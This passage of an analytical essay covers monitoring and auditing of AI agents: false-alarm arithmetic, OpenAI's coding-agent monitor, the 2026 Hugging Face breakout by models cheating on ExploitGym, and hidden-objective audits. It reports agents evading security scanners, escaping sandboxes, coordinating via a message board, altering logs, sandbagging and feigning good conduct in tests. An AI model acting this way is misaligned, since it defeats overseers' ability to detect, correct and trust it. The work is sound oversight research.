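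The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, but it was a search for serious intrusions, and a month later the company reported the less severe cases involving government websites. The review also relied on Claude to judge Claude models, which could be a problem if the reviewer applies the same standard of acceptable persistence as the models it reviews.

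A company can test its monitor by planting known violations in the records and counting how many it catches. If it catches 45 out of 50, a month with no detections is some evidence that few violations of that kind occurred. It is weaker evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring attempts by AI systems to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only reflect training that taught the model to game it.

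## How many alerts: Axelsson's calculation and OpenAI's coding agents

Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for intrusions. Reading each one for 15 minutes would have taken people 2.3 million hours, or more than a thousand working years. Nearly all work is harmless, so whether people can read all of a monitor's alerts depends mostly on how often it flags harmless work.

### Base rate and precision

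The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, before anyone considers the alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that point to bad cases. To calculate one from the other, write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, b × N are bad, and a share d of those raise an alert. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and a share f of those raise an alert too. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts gives

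precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1% of people who test positive are sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

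When bad cases are rare, at least half of the alerts are real only if the false alarm rate is no higher than about the share of cases that are bad multiplied by the share of bad cases the monitor catches. If one agent session in 100,000 is bad, even a monitor that catches every bad session needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower for half of its alerts to be real.

### Axelsson's office network

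Axelsson, then a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the formula to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed the network produced a million log records and suffered two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 records with traces of an intrusion in every million, or 2 in 100,000.

Suppose a detector catches all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It also flags about ten harmless records a day, so only about two thirds of its alerts are real. If it catches 70% of the bad records with the same false alarm rate, that share falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it flags about 1,000 harmless records a day, and the share falls to 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness.

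*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version of the paper, compares this requirement with published tests. Axelsson found that every anomaly detector he reviewed had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high, while some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the target. The evidence on anomaly detectors was thin and is now more than 25 years old.

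Axelsson also concedes that the example doesn't fit some uses of anomaly detection well. Someone who takes over an account for weeks affects far more than ten records. So does an AI agent that misbehaves throughout a long assignment, and a monitor that scores the whole assignment has more evidence.

### A million agent sessions a day

A hypothetical company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are bad. Its monitor catches 80% of the bad ones, and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alert.

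| False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Precision | Hours of review a day | Real alerts if only the threshold changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,008 | 8 | 0.08% | 2,502 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 8 | 0.8% | 252 | 5.3 |
| 0.01% | 108 | 8 | 7% | 27 | 2.9 |
| 0.001% | 18 | 8 | 44% | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The company needs more than 300 analysts working eight-hour days to find eight bad sessions if the false alarm rate is 1%, but one analyst can find them in a morning if the rate is 0.001%.

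The last column shows why the company can't simply raise the threshold. Its figures are based on a model in which anomaly scores follow a bell curve among harmless sessions and the same curve, shifted upward, among bad ones. In that model, a monitor that catches 80% of bad sessions at a 1% false alarm rate catches only 14% of them at 0.001%, so it would need better evidence to keep catching 80%.

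Most detectors tested so far fall in the upper part of the table or above it. TraceAegis had a false alarm rate of about 3% in its best clinic test, which would mean 30,000 false alarms a day here. The one-sided CUSUM test, with one false alarm in about 930 days, roughly matches the 0.1% row. In PRODIGAL's best-known result, two or three of the top 50 were real cases, a precision of about 5%.

Published evidence on how many alerts people can handle is limited. PRODIGAL's David Bader thought an analyst could handle five a day. At that rate, the top row requires about 2,000 analysts and the bottom row four. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but he cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggests that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. Even in the bottom row,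 more than half are false. Security analysts might be more patient if they found eight serious cases every day, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor scores whole sessions or individual actions. If each session contains 200 actions and the monitor scores every action separately, a false alarm rate of 0.001% per action produces about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of ten.

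Precision is much lower for an agent that was misaligned from the start and behaves steadily. When a detector compares such an agent with its own history, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so precision equals the base rate. With ten bad sessions in a million, one alert in 100,000 is real, whatever the threshold.

### OpenAI's monitor

In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the sessions of coding agents that its staff used in their own work. In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, covering more than 99.9% of the traffic. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

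Since "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one trajectory in 20,000 (0.005%) led to a moderate alert. There were about seven of these alerts a day. Even if all of them were false, the false alarm rate would be very low. At that rate, the fleet of a million sessions would produce about 50 alerts a day, which would take about 12 hours to review.

The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It does not use a baseline. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It obscured suspicious content and split up the work so that no single step looked like a problem, before settling on an approach that followed the rules. A monitor that judges content can flag this behavior every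 time it happens, while a baseline built from the agent's own history would count it as normal once the agent had done it often enough.

The case also led OpenAI to rewrite the agent's instructions, which had encouraged the behavior. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

How many alerts a monitor like this produces depends on how serious an act must be to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had its new model, GPT-6 Astra, redo the last part of each one with simulated tools. The monitor rated the results on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34 of them (0.063%) got a 3 or higher. Level 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Another 13.6% of the tasks got a 1 or a 2, often because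 the model had overstated its success or its confidence.

At these rates, a million sessions a day would produce about 630 serious flags and 136,000 minor ones. Reading each day's serious flags would take about 157 hours, and reading all the flags would take more than 34,000. The minor flags aren't necessarily false alarms. If one session in seven contains some small dishonesty or overreach, the base rate is high, and there are more real cases than people can read.

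### A model watching its own kind

OpenAI uses one of its most capable models to monitor similar models. When the company announced the system, a commenter objected that a model that had begun to scheme might not report itself. Monitoring exists because people don't fully trust the models, so it seems odd to trust one of them with the monitoring.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company should measure collusion, but gave two reasons for using the strongest models anyway. The main misalignment OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it, rather than a long-term plan that copies might share. OpenAI also checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

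Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad sessions independently, 4% of bad sessions get past both, but if they miss the same sessions, 20% still do. Older models from the same company might miss some of the same sessions, since developers sometimes train one model on another's output. A model from a different developer would be a more independent check.

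The researcher also expected monitors to notice if a model planned to evade them, because models at the time seemed unable to control what their written reasoning revealed. That argument is weaker now. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or subject of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Because the models were told to control their reasoning, these results don't show how often they would do so without being asked.

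### Why few alerts don't measure missed cases

The number of real alerts is the number of bad cases multiplied by the detection rate. A company that knows only the number of real alerts can't work out the other two. If OpenAI's monitor catches 90% of scheming, two cases in five months would have had a 1% chance of raising no alerts. If it catches 1%, a hundred cases would have had a 37% chance of raising none.

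Axelsson also warns that when bad cases are rare, almost every session without an alert is harmless, however poor the detector. In the fleet example, a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of sessions correctly.

According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real use. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, which is reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice. It also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

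In September, OpenAI ran a harder test. It gave models a real coding task and a secret one, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights, and told them to hide the secret task from monitors. A specialized monitor that could read the entire trajectory caught almost all of the successful sabotage. The monitoring system in regular use did less well. It ranks problems by priority and pages the security team only for the top priority, which Astra sometimes avoided. A monitor can therefore detect an act but rank it too low for anyone to review it in time.

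### What the August 2026 incident report adds

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and were looking for ways to cheat on it. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the damage.

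OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitors OpenAI had described in March were not running on the evaluations in the incident. Their 99.9% coverage applied to coding agents that staff used. The share of traffic monitored is a poor measure of risk if the total excludes the most dangerous work.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

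Other warnings did reach people. The agents had been using Artifactory, a server for installing software packages, to leave notes for each other. An internal team saw an agent doing this in late May and also saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network for openings. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using Artifactory both to exchange notes and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

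The breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later, on July 11. The alert had been correct, and the responders had correctly identified its cause, but they made the wrong decision about what to do. Their mistake resembles the one at Société Générale, where staff closed alerts once they had an explanation, although here the explanation was true. When another alert came on July 5, after an Artifactory outage, those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was.

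On July 19, another alert flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts, and the resulting investigation exposed the whole operation. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI adds that some models tried to erase or alter their logs to fool the software that graded them, but that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors used.

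OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe enough, the run would have continued only if someone had shown that the alert was false. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because some of them will interrupt legitimate work.

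### When the flaw is in the shared model

Axelsson's calculation treats bad cases as rare and largely independent. That fits a fleet in which outsiders hijack a few agents, but not one whose agents all run on the same misaligned model.

Suppose two hypothetical companies each run a million sessions a day. At the first, outsiders hijack ten unrelated sessions every day. At the second, all sessions share a model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes one session in 1,000 bad. The second company's expected number of bad sessions is also ten a day (1% × 1,000), so its base rate is the same, but the actual number will be either zero or about 1,000 a day.

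Suppose both monitors catch 80% of bad sessions and have a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Random alerts to read for a 95% chance of finding a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hijacked sessions | 10,008 | 8 | About 3,100 |
| Shared model with the flaw | 10,790 | 800 | 39 |
| Shared model without the flaw | 10,000 | 0 | None to find |

At the first company, an analyst needs almost 800 hours to be reasonably sure of finding one real case, and learns little from it about the other nine. At the second, about ten hours of careful reading are enough if the flaw exists, and one confirmed case is evidence about every copy of the model. The second company therefore needs to recognize only one bad session and then ask whether other copies would do the same.

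By July 23, four days after the alert that exposed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It found and stopped one more version on July 29. It also halted training and use of models derived from the research model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar decision about another internal model, which had worked its way around several restrictions. OpenAI paused everyone's access to that model, although the incidents had occurred in particular sessions.

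The total number of alerts could also reveal a flawed model, since 10,790 a day is well above 10,000 and chance would normally move the total by only about 100. But the company has to know that a sound model would produce about 10,000. If it learned the usual number from the flawed model's own records, it would treat 10,790 as normal.

Shared flaws also have a disadvantage. An 80% detection rate can mean that the monitor catches 80% of the sessions affected by any given flaw, or that it catches every session affected by four flaws out of five and none affected by the fifth. With the fifth flaw, the monitor would miss all 1,000 bad sessions every day, and more sessions would not help.

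Copies of a model also don't all act alike. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident at about 1,200, each in a separate test environment. They influenced each other through the message board, so their misconduct would not have been independent even without their shared training. Yet OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board and refused to take part. An analyst who happened to examine one of those agents would have judged the model too favorably.

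The misconduct was also concentrated in certain tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A company that first investigates alerts from its hardest or impossible tasks may find a shared flaw much sooner than one that picks alerts at random.

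### Grouping alerts and reviewing in stages

Defenders of baselining have two practical answers to the problem of false alarms. One is to group alerts by agent before anyone reads them. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 agents that run 100 sessions each, and the false alarm rate is 0.1%. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, but if they occur independently, only one or two harmless agents will have three or more. If one agent is responsible for all ten bad sessions, it will almost certainly have at least three alerts. An analyst can then find it by checking two or three agents instead of 1,008 separate alerts.

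In practice, false alarms cluster by agent too. An agent whose job is to probe the network for weaknesses may raise ten alerts every day for good reasons, so the list will be longer than this. Grouping by agent also fails if the ten bad sessions come from ten different agents, since most of those agents will have only one alert each. A flaw in a shared model can produce that pattern. The company would do better to group those alerts by model and type of behavior, so that 800 agents with one similar alert each appear as a single problem.

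OpenAI groups evidence by trajectory and by account. Its monitor for long-running agents examines the whole trajectory, because each step can look acceptable on its own. In an example from OpenAI, a security scanner blocked an agent from using a login token, so the agent split the token in two and put it back together later. OpenAI also tracks risk by account to catch people who misuse its models. An account that passes a threshold can get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one.

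The other answer is to review in stages. A quick first stage checks everything, and a slower, more careful one checks only what the first has flagged. In OpenAI's system against misuse, for example, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides which are dangerous.

In the fleet example, a first stage with a 1% false alarm rate passes on 8 real alerts and 10,000 false ones. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 0.1% of the false ones. People then receive about 17 alerts a day, 7 of them real, and can read them all in a little over four hours. The overall detection rate falls from 80% to 72%, a small loss given how many false alarms the second stage removes.

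This works only if the second stage uses better evidence than the first. If both stages count the same actions, the second will probably also flag a harmless session that the first flagged. A reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning, or tests whether its code works, can correct many of the first stage's mistakes.

But a second stage, like the reasoning layer in Google's product, receives only the sessions that the first stage passes on. If the first stage compares each agent with its own history, using a 1% threshold, and the ten bad sessions a day come from agents that have always behaved this way, it passes on an average of 0.1 bad sessions a day. Even a perfect reviewer would then find only one in every hundred bad sessions, or about one every ten days. If all the bad sessions came from the same flaw in a shared model, finding one could still be enough to expose the flaw, provided the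 reviewer judged the session by what the agent did and not by how unusual it was.

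## Models trained with a hidden goal: comparison with an outside reference

To judge an agent by what it did rather than by how unusual its behavior was, a reviewer needs a standard that does not come from the agent. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find such a standard. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to identify it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four succeeded. A baseline built from the model's own history would have been useless because the model had its goal before any team recorded its behavior.

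### A model trained to please its graders

The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages of training. The model first learned from text that included made-up documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The fictitious paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

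All of the model's odd behavior came from one motive, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. An auditor had to discover that motive to win.

An auditor who knew what normally goes into an omelette could notice the chocolate, but finding the motive was harder. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes with this model depended on access to the training data, which contained the made-up documents.

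Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) add in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded even with tens of researcher-hours.

People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same task to AI auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single auditor found the goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so the auditors probably shared some blind spots, or the combining step lost some correct answers. The researchers had also used the audited model while developing the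 auditors, which may have inflated both figures.

### AuditBench and the success rate of each method

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of writing programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training it either on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior. Before this step, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts. With the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the rate fell to about 2%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary.

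The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Share of audits that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many fragments of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
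| A second model that dictated the opening words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A version of the target with its internal activity adjusted toward honesty | 22.3% |

Asking the target to write the user's message can reveal what the target learned in training. Some targets had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this behavior through chat alone. When these targets had to write user messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then made the same claim and received only positive feedback. This method worked in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on models whose behavior was more weakly concealed.

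The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

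These figures are detection rates without a matching false alarm rate. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the auditor was instructed to find it. A company with an unfamiliar model would also need to know how often the auditor reports a hidden goal in a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor put the models through simulated situations, and a researcher who did not know which were which reviewed the results. He classified all five correctly within two hours.

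On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these were hard to notice among the many milder problems in its summary and average scores. The choice of reference also mattered. Compared with the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would the two harmless models, which also misbehaved more than that public version.

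The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Models that deliberately underperform look much more like models making honest mistakes. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which the auditing team examined two such models and three harmless ones, and classified only one of the five correctly.

### Why an agent's past and its copies fail together

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A deployed agent usually keeps the same weights from one session to the next, and its copies share those weights, so all their sessions are samples from the same source. If one agent answers a thousand recipe requests, or a thousand copies answer one each, about the same share of the recipes will include chocolate.

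An own-history baseline and a peer baseline therefore estimate the same quantity, so a company that uses both is running the same check twice. The two can still differ if an agent has its own instructions or memory, or if an attacker has hijacked it. But comparing them then shows only what is particular to that agent, and misses anything the agents share through their weights. The two baselines are separate for people. Ana Montes, for example, was spying for Cuba, but her colleagues were not.

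A different model from the same developer is only a partial improvement as a reference. The 2025 study *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models tend to make the same errors, and that they share substantially more of them when they have the same developer or base architecture.

### What remains to compare with

Five other references are available, at least to a developer. A checkpoint (first row) is a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

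| Reference | What it could reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Anything that later training changed | The flaw was already there |
| Model from another developer | Habits that one developer's training produced | Both models learned the same flaw |
| Written specification | Conduct that breaks a rule, however common it is | The rule is missing, or encourages the conduct |
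| Training data | The documents or tasks that taught the behavior | The relevant data is rare, or no particular data is responsible |
| Internal activity | Knowledge or plans that the model does not mention | The method of reading it overlooks or invents something |

A written specification is the simplest outside reference. It can prohibit something the agent does every day, but the flaw can also be in the specification itself, as when OpenAI's own instructions encouraged a coding agent to work around restrictions.

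An auditor can find the cause of a hidden goal by searching the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI auditors search only the text from the first stage of training, the auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious Oxford paper almost immediately. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse. They mostly searched the data from the later stage because they seemed to expect misalignment to come from there.

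### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Kocher and colleagues' method looks for what changed when a developer gave an existing model further training. Both versions read the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 samples. At each position, each version gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The software calculates

change = score after further training − score before

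and notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists across all 30,000 positions. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of a news article, where it would almost never write the word.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to an open copy of the model with 52 biases, which other researchers had built from Llama 3.3 70B. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The top four were forms of "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth, and "chocolate" was eighth. Words for colors also appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

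This is impressive for a method that isn't given specific biases to look for. But it is better at suggesting where to look than at establishing a model's goal. The researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate," "decimal" and "population" and would still have to work out what the model did with them.

The comparison also depends on a clean earlier version. If "chocolate" scores 2.0 before the further training and 3.5 after it, the change of 1.5 may put the word on the list. But the change is zero if the word already scored 3.5 before that training. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, a checkpoint saved between the two stages would already have contained information about the fictitious paper. Comparing it with the finished model could have revealed new habits, but perhaps not the knowledge behind them.

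### Comparing models from different developers

A model from another developer can serve as a reference when no clean checkpoint exists. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their software learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, and reserves part of it for patterns that occur in only one model.

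The comparison revealed a feature in Qwen associated with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in Llama associated with American exceptionalism, although nobody had specified what to look for. Adjusting the Qwen feature changed how the model handled topics sensitive in China, and strengthening the Llama feature made that model assert American superiority.

The dedicated sections of the dictionary captured more of the real differences in an artificial test but also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking a harmless one. Simpler tools may do nearly as well. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe how two models differ performed about as well as a method based on internal features.

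*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Models from different developers are more independent than these correlations suggest, because even independent forecasters would have correlated errors. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

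*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides better evidence. It corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These studies measured mistakes rather than goals. But developers train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods, so two developers could produce models with the same flaw without either copying the other.

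### Translating internal activity into text

The tool Graves mentioned in her case for AI counterintelligence turns a model's activations into sentences. Activations are the numbers that represent the model's internal state at each token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to examine.

1. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
2. The second learns to turn an activation into a short text.
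3. The third sees only that text and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information that was in the activation. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average error / average error when always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 means the text didn't help, and 1 means the reconstruction was perfect. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

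A good score doesn't guarantee that the sentences are true, so the researchers also tested whether editing them had the expected effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit." The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and shifted the model's activation by the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

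Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then tested the tool on the model with the hidden goal. In a typical success, the AI auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read the tool's text description of the model's activations during that answer. The text described the chocolate as an example of known reward model biases. Without access to the training data, auditors with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors that had only other tools. The goal was therefore readable in the model itself, although auditors with the tool still usually failed to find it.

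The text often contains false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes that recur across several tokens more than single claims. The result also depends on which layer of the model the tool reads. At a later layer, the text mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so it would not have revealed the motive. At 300 tokens of explanation per activation, reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating three million tokens of text, so Anthropic considers the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring.

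Another complication is that the copy that writes the explanations starts with the weights of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may report honestly even if the original model would not, since training rewards it for describing the activation fully. This is plausible, but other models have learned to evade monitors of their internal activity when training rewarded them for it. The explanations are the strongest evidence when an independent source, such as the training data, confirms them.

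### Are planted goals easier to find?

All these audits used goals that researchers had planted, and planting a goal may leave unusual traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. They compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first few tokens of random web text. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

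Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because every training example was about the same subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. A goal that emerged gradually over months of varied training might leave no such traces, in which case an auditing method that relies on them would miss the goal.

Defenders of these audits can reply, in part, that some planted goals are hard to find. The success rate on AuditBench's hardest models was 22.2%. They can also point out that Kocher and colleagues' method outperformed Minder and colleagues' at every tested mixture of specialized and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text as specialized.

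Similar methods have also explained flaws that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model kept returning to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The political features in Qwen and Llama were not planted for a test either.

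But none of these natural flaws was a concealed goal, and researchers had already seen the Russian answers before they looked for a cause. The objection therefore still applies to the most important case, a natural hidden goal. It is hard to settle by experiment because nobody knows the correct answer in that case. The published success rates could be too high for such goals. They could also be too low for the best current auditors, since AuditBench's auditor was a small model that often failed to use its tools. It never tried the simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

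### What investigators can do with a model but not with a spy

Graves points out that investigators can pause, copy and interrogate an AI agent in ways they cannot with a human officer. When the Defense Intelligence Agency questioned Montes in 1996, it alerted her to its suspicions. AuditBench's auditor conducted 896 separate investigations with each set of tools, and no target remembered the previous ones.

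Investigators can also replay a situation with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, and in every case signs of test awareness became less frequent or stayed about the same. Investigators can also look for test awareness that the model doesn't state. On one popular coding benchmark, the translated activations of Opus 4.6 indicated test awareness on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had made available.

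Interviewing more copies of a model doesn't give investigators more independent evidence, since a thousand copies that all recognize the same test may all behave well in it. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an employee's unauthorized request to release another AI model. The refusal alone would have looked like good conduct, but in its private reasoning the saboteur had considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later.
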